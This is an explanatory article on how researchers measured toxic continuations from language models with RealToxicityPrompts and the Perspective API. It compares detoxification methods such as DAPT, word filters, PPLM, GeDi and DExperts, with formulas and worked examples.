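# Comparative evaluations of methods for reducing toxic output from language models

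## Toxic continuations and how they are measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage (the prompt), it can write what comes next (the continuation). Because it learned from enormous amounts of web text, some of what it writes is insulting, hateful or threatening. Detoxification methods make such output rarer, and the base model is the model before any of them is applied. From 2020 on, researchers compared several of these methods: further training on harmless text, lists of banned words, and techniques that leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks each next word. For these comparisons, they needed a common way to provoke toxic text and to count it. Most used the ones introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020).

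### How a model continues a prompt

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. At each position $t$ it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_{t,u})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far and $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

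Sampling from the whole vocabulary produces gibberish, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that, taken together, are drawn too often. Searching for the most probable text instead produces repetitive loops. They proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. With $p = 0.9$ and leading tokens at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.08, the set contains those four tokens, which total 0.93, and the top token's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. Gehman and colleagues used $p = 0.9$ and generated up to 20 tokens, roughly half a sentence. Later comparisons mostly kept both settings.

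A token's probability depends on what tended to follow similar text in the training data, whether polite or abusive. GPT-2, the OpenAI model at the centre of the early comparisons, was trained on about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of them were toxic, although OpenAI had already screened out a list of offensive Reddit forums. GPT-1 was trained on books, and in a sample of 100,000 sentences from that collection, 9.1% were toxic. Of the five models in the study, it also needed the fewest attempts to produce something toxic without a prompt. A cleaner corpus was also associated with less toxic output. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus in which only 0.6% of documents are toxic. Without a prompt, that model produced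 something toxic in 16% of batches of 25 texts, compared with 33% for GPT-2.

A harmless prompt can still lead to toxic text, because harmless openings often have well-known rude endings. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model in the study to produce toxic text stop just after an opening quotation mark, or partway through a stock phrase such as "full of". One prompt was about starting to think that a woman is "full". GPT-2 continued it once with water and swimming, which scored 0.019 on the toxicity scale described next, and once with the obvious obscenity, which scored 0.925. Both endings were in the nucleus, so GPT-2 could produce either one by chance.

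### Toxicity as the Perspective API defines it

A single test run produces 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts, or some 2.5 million short texts, which is too many for people to read. Gehman and colleagues scored them with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw has since retrained the classifier more than once and, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will keep it running only until December 31, 2026.

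For each text, the API returns a number between 0 and 1. The developer documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes this number as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute in question. Welbl and colleagues point out that a higher score reflects greater certainty by the classifier, so a text that scores 0.7 is no more severe than one that scores 0.5. A mild insult that every reader recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of them would miss. Jigsaw offers a separate attribute, severe toxicity, for the worst language, but the detoxification comparisons mostly don't use it.

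The score needs care even when it is read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues took it at face value because Jigsaw had calibrated it, adjusting scores to match observed frequencies. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jigsaw did this on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mixture found nowhere in practice. Suppose that one continuation in ten is toxic, and that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to an even chance that the text is toxic, and a score of 0.5 to one chance in ten. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is therefore best read as a convention.

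Hartmann and colleagues also found that the definition doesn't match the labels used to train the classifier. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators required only one of the two. The API also scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom. It is still usable for large counts, since Gehman and colleagues agreed with its classifications 80% of the time when they checked 100 GPT-2 continuations.

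### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They split it into sentences, discarded any shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with the Perspective API. Because toxic sentences are rare online and a random sample would have contained few of them, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They then removed text that was not English and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human continuation. The API scored each half separately. This left 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The average prompt is under 12 tokens long.

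By design, about half of the complete sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22% of the prompts did. So at least 27,000 of the prompts labelled "non-toxic", more than a third, are the openings of sentences that scored as toxic once complete. *GLaM* (2021), the paper that introduced a large language model of that name, also reports that the original human continuations of mild prompts are toxic surprisingly often because of how the sentences were selected. Such prompts are harmless to read but tend to lead to toxic text, which makes the benchmark harsher than a random sample of web text would be.

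### Scores of unmodified models

Let $s_{ij}$ be the Perspective score of the $j$-th of $k$ continuations of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts in all. Gehman and colleagues set $k = 25$ and reported two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst score for each prompt and averages over prompts:

$$\text{Expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. In the formula, $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

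$$\text{Toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right)$$

GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48, meaning that nearly half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) later measured the larger GPT-2 Large and GPT-3 Ada on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and got almost the same result.

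| Unmodified model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 | Gehman and colleagues |
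| CTRL, web setting | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Gehman and colleagues |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 | Gehman and colleagues |
| Model trained on C4 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 | Welbl and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | – | 0.527 | – | 0.520 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-3 Ada | – | 0.525 | – | 0.515 | Liu and colleagues |

Model size makes little difference here. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, but their toxicity scores are about the same. The prompt matters much more. CTRL, a 2019 model that writes in the style of a chosen source, was clearly less toxic than the others when it wrote Wikipedia-style text without a prompt, but most of that advantage disappeared with prompts from the benchmark.

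All of these models are now several generations old. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested open models from 2023 and 2024 on prompts from another collection, DecodingTrust. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had toxicity probabilities of 20 to 22% on non-toxic prompts and 98 to 99% on toxic ones. The version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions had probabilities of 2.6% and 63%. The difference between the 20% here and GPT-2's 48% doesn't show that base models have improved, because Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity probability as an average score across outputs. The two versions of Llama can be compared more safely because both were tested in the same way.

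### The effect of the number of draws

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of continuations are toxic. Suppose each continuation of a prompt has a 1% chance of being toxic. The chance that 25 independent draws are all harmless is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%, so the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

If each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation from the same model is about 10% with 10 draws and 63% with 100. For any per-draw risk $r$ between 0 and 1, this chance is $1 - (1-r)^k$, which approaches 1 as the number of draws $k$ grows.

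In a recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with the small GPT-2, using nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 20 tokens as before. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried the same risk, 25 draws would give a toxicity probability of 66%, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured. The different selection of prompts may explain part of the gap, but uneven risk would produce a gap even with the same prompts. If half the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half did so 8.4% of the time, the single-draw average would still be 4.2%, but the toxicity probability would be only 44%. This is because extra draws barely raise the probability for prompts that are already almost certain to yield something toxic, and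 cannot raise it for prompts that never do.

Expected maximum toxicity depends on the number of draws in the same way, since another draw can raise a maximum and can never lower it. If $F(s)$ is the share of a prompt's possible continuations with a score of $s$ or less, then all $k$ draws stay at or below $s$ with probability $F(s)^k$, and the expected maximum is

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - F(s)^k\right) ds$$

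which grows with $k$. Gehman and colleagues showed the effect directly by resampling from a pool of 10,000 texts that each model had written without a prompt. For GPT-2 the expected maximum was 0.44 with 25 draws and 0.65 with 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 draws, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

Scores based on different numbers of continuations per prompt therefore should not be ranked together. This affects the first comparison of detoxification methods, in which Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which steers the model with a classifier and was too slow to run more often. The smaller number probably explains part of PPLM's good result.

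Whether to measure the worst of 25 continuations depends on the use. *GLaM* argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for an application, and a rate that low is easier to detect with many continuations per prompt. Someone who wants to know how often a single reply will be toxic needs the single-draw rate instead. Both standard measures also use only the highest score for each prompt, so a prompt with one continuation at 0.6 and 24 near zero counts the same as a prompt with all 25 at 0.6. The 20-token limit also causes errors. Welbl and colleagues observed that such a short text can give too little context for a judgment, and that cutting it off mid-word sometimes leaves a fragment that looks like a swear word.

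### Fluency and diversity

A model that writes nothing would do perfectly on both toxicity measures; the *GLaM* experiment in fact gave empty continuations a score of 0. So the comparisons also need some check that the text is still worth reading. For fluency the usual check is output perplexity. A second language model $q$ reads a continuation of $n$ tokens, and the calculation records how well it predicted each one:

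$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that $q$ predicted the tokens as well, on average, as a uniform guess among 25 tokens would. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the second model and averaged perplexity over continuations; unmodified GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25.45. Some studies also report the detoxified model's own perplexity on a fixed, human-written text, which tests how well it predicts ordinary language.

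Low output perplexity is a doubtful sign of quality, because very predictable text is dull. Holtzman and colleagues compared human text with GPT-2 Large output, using passages of up to 200 tokens. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Always choosing the most likely next token lowered perplexity to 1.50, and 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 22.73, while nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ gave 13.13. They concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing. Detoxification papers generally treat lower perplexity as better. This is reasonable as long as the figures stay above the human level, though a method that made the output blander would still score better.

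Diversity measures exist to catch that blandness. Liu and colleagues follow Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), who complained in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that chat systems answer almost anything with a safe "I don't know". For the 25 continuations of one prompt,

$$\text{Dist-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

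and the reported figure is the average over prompts. GPT-2 Large scored 0.58 for single words (Dist-1) and 0.85 for both pairs and triples. There is not much room above 0.85. A continuation of 20 words contains only 19 pairs and 18 triples, so even with no repetition at all Dist-2 would stop at 0.95 and Dist-3 at 0.90.

Dist-n counts sequences whether or not they make sense, so words picked at random from a dictionary would score near the maximum. Holtzman and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a different diversity measure. Text sampled from the full vocabulary was slightly more varied than human writing, but it scored 0.67 on a combined test of human judgment and statistics, against 0.97 for nucleus sampling. The same pattern appears among detoxification methods. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GeDi, which reweights every candidate token with the help of a smaller model, had both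 the highest Dist-1 and the worst perplexity.

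## How the compared methods work

All the detoxification methods compared lower the probability of tokens that lead to toxic text. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) and control tokens do this through further training, which changes the base model's weights. Word filters, vocabulary shifting, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts change the next-token probabilities during generation, without changing the base model's weights.

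A small example makes several of the methods comparable. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens and that the second is an insult. The base model gives the insult a probability of 0.4. Two helper models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text, give different probabilities for the same position:

| Token | Base model | Non-toxic model | Toxic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (harmless) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
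| Second (insult) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third (harmless) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

### Further training: DAPT and control tokens

DAPT continues a model's original training on a narrower collection of text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Don't Stop Pretraining* to make general models better at specialised work. After a second phase of training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or reviews, a model classified texts from the same field more accurately. Gehman and colleagues applied the method to toxicity by treating non-toxic text as the field.

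They scored the documents of the OpenWebText Corpus with the Perspective API and kept the 2% with the lowest scores, about 150,000 documents. They then trained the small GPT-2 on these documents for three passes, with the usual objective of a language model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the set of documents and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of each next token in the documents. Afterwards the model generates text the same way as before, but with the new weights. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-2 Large and 63 million tokens of clean text. DAPT has no single strength setting, so its effect depends on the choice of documents, the number of passes and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

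The 2% cut-off is much stricter than needed to exclude toxic documents. The highest toxicity score in the clean set was 0.032, while about 98% of the corpus scores below the usual threshold of 0.5. DAPT therefore also discards nearly all of the harmless documents, and those it keeps probably contain relatively little argument, joking or quoted speech.

Training only on clean documents may limit how much the model unlearns. A toxic continuation becomes less likely only because other continuations become more likely and the probabilities must add up to 1. If the clean documents rarely contain text resembling the start of a quarrel, training does little to change how the model continues one. Gehman and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons why some toxicity remains: the model may have memorised toxic text during its original training, or toxic examples may be unusually hard to unlearn.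 For comparison, they also trained a model on the most toxic documents, which had an average toxicity score of 0.59.

Control tokens also require further training. Gehman and colleagues took a random sample of documents, again about 150,000, put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker at the beginning of each, and trained GPT-2 on them. At generation time, they put the non-toxic marker before every prompt. In principle, the model learns from both kinds of text, and the marker determines which kind it generates. The idea comes from CTRL, a model that writes in the style of a chosen source.

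The weakness is the sample, because only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. If the markers follow that threshold, a random sample of 150,000 documents contains only about 3,000 toxic ones. The non-toxic marker would then precede almost all the training text, including documents with an occasional toxic sentence. Because it nearly always appears, the marker would carry little information and should have only a small effect on what the model writes.

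### Word filters and vocabulary shifting

A word filter sets the probability of certain tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens at the current position, the new probabilities are

$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in B} P(u)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, blocking the insult leaves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, which become 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. The first token remains twice as likely as the third. Of all the changes that rule out the insult completely, this one stays closest to the base model, at least by the standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

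Gehman and colleagues blocked words from a public list of profanity and slurs. Because GPT-2 splits many words into several tokens, they converted each listed word into its token sequence and blocked only the token that would complete it. The model can still write the beginning of a banned word but must then continue with something else, which can leave an odd fragment or a misspelling that readers recognise anyway.

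The larger limitation is that toxicity often doesn't depend on particular words. Liu and colleagues give the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where continuing with "her" leads towards violence and "his" probably doesn't, but a filter couldn't reasonably ban "her". A filter also blocks its words in every context, including a news report that quotes an insult or a discussion of why people find it offensive.

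Vocabulary shifting replaces the outright ban with a bonus or penalty for every token. Gehman and colleagues learned two numbers for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, one measuring its association with toxic text and the other with non-toxic text. They trained these numbers on equal amounts of both kinds, taken from the two ends of the toxicity scale, while they kept GPT-2 itself fixed. During generation they added the non-toxic number $w_v$, multiplied by a strength $\beta$, to each token's logit:

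$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} + \beta\, w_v$$

Adding $\beta w_v$ to a token's logit multiplies its weight by $e^{\beta w_v}$, because the softmax function exponentiates logits. At the paper's setting of $\beta = 3$, a token with $w_v = -1$ keeps about 5% of its weight. If the other two tokens in the example had $w_v = 0$, the insult's probability would fall from 0.40 to about 0.03.

Unlike a hand-made list, the learned numbers can cover words that are only somewhat more common in toxic text. But each token gets the same adjustment wherever it appears, so vocabulary shifting can't distinguish the two uses of "her" either. A larger $\beta$ suppresses more toxic text but also pushes every sentence, whatever its topic, towards the vocabulary of the cleanest documents.

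### PPLM: changing the model's activations

To take context into account, a method has to evaluate the text as a whole. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did this with a small, single-layer classifier that has about a thousand parameters per class. It averages the base model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token) over the text and predicts from the average whether the text is toxic. They trained it on labelled comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge.

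The method, known as PPLM, then uses the classifier to change the base model's activations. All the models in these comparisons are transformers, a type of network that stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for each token it has processed. The earlier text affects the next token only through these stored vectors, written together as $H_t$. PPLM searches for a correction $\Delta H_t$ that makes the classifier more likely to label the text non-toxic.

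The correction starts at zero. The model first computes probabilities for the next token. No token has been drawn yet, so PPLM feeds the model a weighted average of all token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), with the probabilities as weights. This gives the classifier an estimate of where the text is heading. PPLM then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each stored number would affect the classifier's output, and takes a step in the direction that raises the probability of the non-toxic class $a$:

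$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\eta$ (the paper's $\alpha$) sets how strongly the method controls the output. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues repeated the step ten times for every token, with $\eta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 1$, the division makes each step 0.02 long, so ten steps can move a layer's stored vectors by at most 0.2 in total.

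Following the gradient without any restraint quickly produces nonsense, because many unnatural activations also satisfy the classifier. PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a penalty on the distance between the changed next-token distribution $\tilde{p}$ and the original $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} \sum_{v} \tilde{p}(v) \log \frac{\tilde{p}(v)}{p(v)}$$

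This is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. PPLM includes the penalty when it computes the gradient, with a weight of $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.01$. The second safeguard comes after the last step, when PPLM blends the two distributions and draws the next token from

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto \tilde{p}(v)^{0.9}\; p(v)^{0.1}$$

If the gradient steps changed the example's probabilities from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, blending the two distributions would give 0.60, 0.015 and 0.38. The insult regains a little probability, but the result stays close to the changed distribution.

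Both safeguards fail if the step size is too large. Dathathri and colleagues showed this in a separate test by steering GPT-2 towards science with a list of scientific words. At a step size of 0.01, the model wrote a plausible paragraph about potatoes and health, but at 0.1 it repeated the word "experiment" until the text ended. Detoxification has no such target words, so the same loop is less likely, but large steps can still produce activations that the model never had in training.

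The two main comparisons used PPLM at very different strengths. Gehman and colleagues kept the published step size of 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to retrain the classifier because GPT-2 Large has longer hidden states. They then tried five step sizes on twenty non-toxic prompts and chose 0.20, ten times the published value. Gehman and colleagues also ran PPLM on GPT-2 Medium but their other methods on GPT-2 Small. For PPLM, they sampled only from the ten most likely tokens at each position, while the other methods used nucleus sampling. A narrower choice of tokens can change toxicity by itself, so their PPLM result doesn't measure the effect of gradient steering alone.

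### GeDi: reweighting every token

A classifier can also act on the next-token probabilities directly, without gradients. Let $c$ be the non-toxic class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given that the text should be non-toxic is proportional to the base model's probability times the probability that the text is non-toxic once that token has been added:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})$$

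Dathathri and colleagues tested this as a baseline for controlling sentiment, and it produced the intended sentiment no more often than unmodified GPT-2 did. The example suggests why, since the rule lowers the insult's probability only from 0.40 to 0.15 if the classifier uses the two helper models' probabilities. The approach also takes a lot of computation with an ordinary classifier, which would have to evaluate a separate text for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at every position.

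*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets the class probabilities with less computation and weights them much more strongly. Its classifier is itself a language model, trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments with the label placed before each one. Running this model once with the non-toxic label and once with the toxic label gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing them shows which class each possible continuation fits better, so two runs replace 50,000. The classifier can be much smaller than the base model, and the released version is based on GPT-2 Medium. It is trained to tell the classes apart as well as to predict text.

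With equal prior probabilities for the two classes, and $\bar{c}$ for the toxic class, GeDi computes

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{s/t}}{P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{s/t} + P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})^{s/t}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the text and $s$ is a scale learned in training (the paper's $\alpha$). It then raises the result to a power $\omega$:

$$P_\omega(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

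At the first position $t = 1$. If $s = 1$ as well, the probability of the non-toxic class after each token in the example is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.625, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.167, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.667$$

GeDi's usual exponent is $\omega = 30$. Raising these values to the 30th power, multiplying by the base probabilities and rescaling gives about 0.22, 0.00 and 0.78. The insult's probability falls to about zero, but the third token becomes the most likely, although the base model gave it half the probability of the first.

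The exponent causes this reversal. The classifier hardly distinguishes between the two harmless tokens, since 0.667 is only 1.067 times 0.625. But $1.067^{30}$ is about 6.9, which outweighs the base model's two-to-one preference for the first token. In this example, the third token overtakes the first at an exponent of about 11. With a larger difference in class probability, such as 0.9 against 0.6, the factor grows to about 190,000, so a word that hardly fits the sentence can become a leading candidate because it is typical of polite comments.

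#### The effect of text length

The exponent $s/t$ keeps the class probability from becoming too extreme as the text grows. Suppose each of the first 20 tokens is 1.5 times as likely under the non-toxic label as under the toxic one. Without the exponent, the combined ratio is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. An insult that is five times as likely under the toxic label would reduce the ratio only to about 670 to 1. The probability of the non-toxic class would still be 0.9985, and with $\omega = 30$ the insult would keep 96% of its weight relative to a neutral token. With the exponent and $s = 1$, it would keep 39%.

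Length normalisation also weakens the weighting for later tokens. If the choice among the three tokens comes after nine tokens that are equally likely under both labels, the probabilities are about 0.59, 0.02 and 0.39. The insult is still unlikely, but the first token is again the most likely. The learned scale $s$ can partly offset this, because a larger value has the same effect as a shorter text.

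#### Token filtering

After the weighting, GeDi removes some tokens. It sorts the vocabulary by class probability, from most to least likely to be non-toxic, and keeps tokens from the top until their weighted probabilities add up to at least $\rho$. It also keeps every token whose class probability is above a threshold $\tau$, because clearly safe tokens don't need filtering. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

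Liu and colleagues used $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.8$. In the first-position example, the third token has the highest class probability, and its weighted probability of 0.78 already exceeds 0.2. Neither of the other tokens reaches the threshold of 0.8, so GeDi removes both and chooses the third token every time. With a real vocabulary, GeDi keeps many more tokens, but the rule still concentrates probability on the tokens the classifier ranks highest, which should make the output less varied.

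In their own detoxification tests, Krause and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.97 and added a bias to the class probabilities. A higher threshold exempts fewer tokens, so other things being equal, their version filtered more strictly than the one in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues also ran GeDi with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This tends to increase the number of different words and make text less predictable, so it may partly explain GeDi's unusual combination of the highest Dist-1 and the worst perplexity.

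### DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

DExperts uses similar ingredients but skips the step of estimating a class probability. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each position, they added the difference between the two models' logits to those of the base model:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

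Here $z_t$, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, this is the same as

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A token gains weight if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and loses weight if the expert assigns it a lower one. If the two probabilities are equal, the token keeps the weight the base model gave it. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2$ after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values.

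In the three-token example, the ratios of expert to anti-expert are 1.67, 0.2 and 2. Squaring them and multiplying by the base probabilities gives

$$0.4 \times 1.67^2 \approx 1.11, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.016, \qquad 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.8$$

Dividing by the total of about 1.93 gives 0.58, 0.01 and 0.42. DExperts almost eliminates the insult, as GeDi does, but the first token is still the most likely. The third would become more likely than the first only if $\alpha$ were above 3.8.

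The two strength settings are on different scales, so 30 is not simply fifteen times as strong as 2. GeDi raises a class probability to a power, and that probability can't exceed 1. A small change in a token's log-ratio between the two labels changes the logarithm of its GeDi weight by about

$$\omega \,\bigl(1 - P(c \mid x_{1:t})\bigr)\, \frac{s}{t}$$

times as much. In DExperts the corresponding factor is always $\alpha$. For the two harmless tokens in the example, GeDi's factor is about 10.6, or roughly five times the DExperts value. It shrinks as the text gets longer and also as the text becomes more clearly non-toxic. DExperts applies the same correction throughout, whether or not the text so far gives any reason for concern.

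#### Truncation before reweighting

The ratio of two small probabilities can be very large, and models estimate the probabilities of rare tokens unreliably. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100, and $\alpha = 2$ squares it to 10,000. The token's weight becomes 1, almost as high as the first token's in the example, although the base model would sample it about once in 10,000 attempts.

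DExperts first applies nucleus sampling to the base model, with $p = 0.9$, and then reweights only the tokens that remain. Its expert and anti-expert models therefore can't bring back tokens that the base model rated as unlikely. GeDi lacks this safeguard because it computes weights for the whole vocabulary.

The drawback of this protection is that if every token in the base model's nucleus is toxic, as may happen after a very toxic prompt, DExperts can only choose the least toxic of them.

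#### Training data and the anti-expert-only version

The training comments came from Jigsaw's Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification challenge. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had labeled it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They left out the comments in between, which sharpens the contrast between the two models but gives them few borderline examples to learn from.

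Because both sets come from the same source, both helper models learn the style of online comments, with its short sentences, strong opinions and many references to the news. The subtraction largely cancels out this shared style and mainly leaves the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version without a separate expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place. Substituting $z_t$ for $z_t^{+}$ gives

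$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\, z_t^{-}\right)$$

This version needs only toxic examples, which is convenient for suppressing a particular kind of language if samples of it can be collected. But the style of online comments no longer cancels out, because the base model was trained on web pages in general, so the formula also penalises harmless features typical of comments. When $\alpha = 2$, it also raises the base model's probabilities to the power of 3, which favours tokens that were already likely and should make the output more repetitive. In the example, it gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22 and 0.17, so the insult remains fairly common.

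Every method in the comparisons except the word filter uses data or scores from Jigsaw. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts learn from comments that Jigsaw published, while DAPT, control tokens and vocabulary shifting use documents scored by Jigsaw's Perspective API. The benchmark uses the same API to measure toxicity, so these methods may gain an advantage by learning what Jigsaw's annotators and classifier treat as toxic, including any mistakes.

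### Expected costs in fluency, diversity and computation

The three-token example also roughly predicts how the decoding-time methods affect quality. The table shows the perplexity the output would have if the base model scored it, and the chance that two independent draws produce the same token, a simple sign of low diversity.

| Method | First token | Insult | Third token | Perplexity under the base model | Chance of two equal draws |
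|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Word filter | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| DExperts, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.82 | 0.45 |
| GeDi, $\omega = 30$, before filtering | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 4.28 | 0.65 |
| GeDi, $\omega = 30$, after filtering | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

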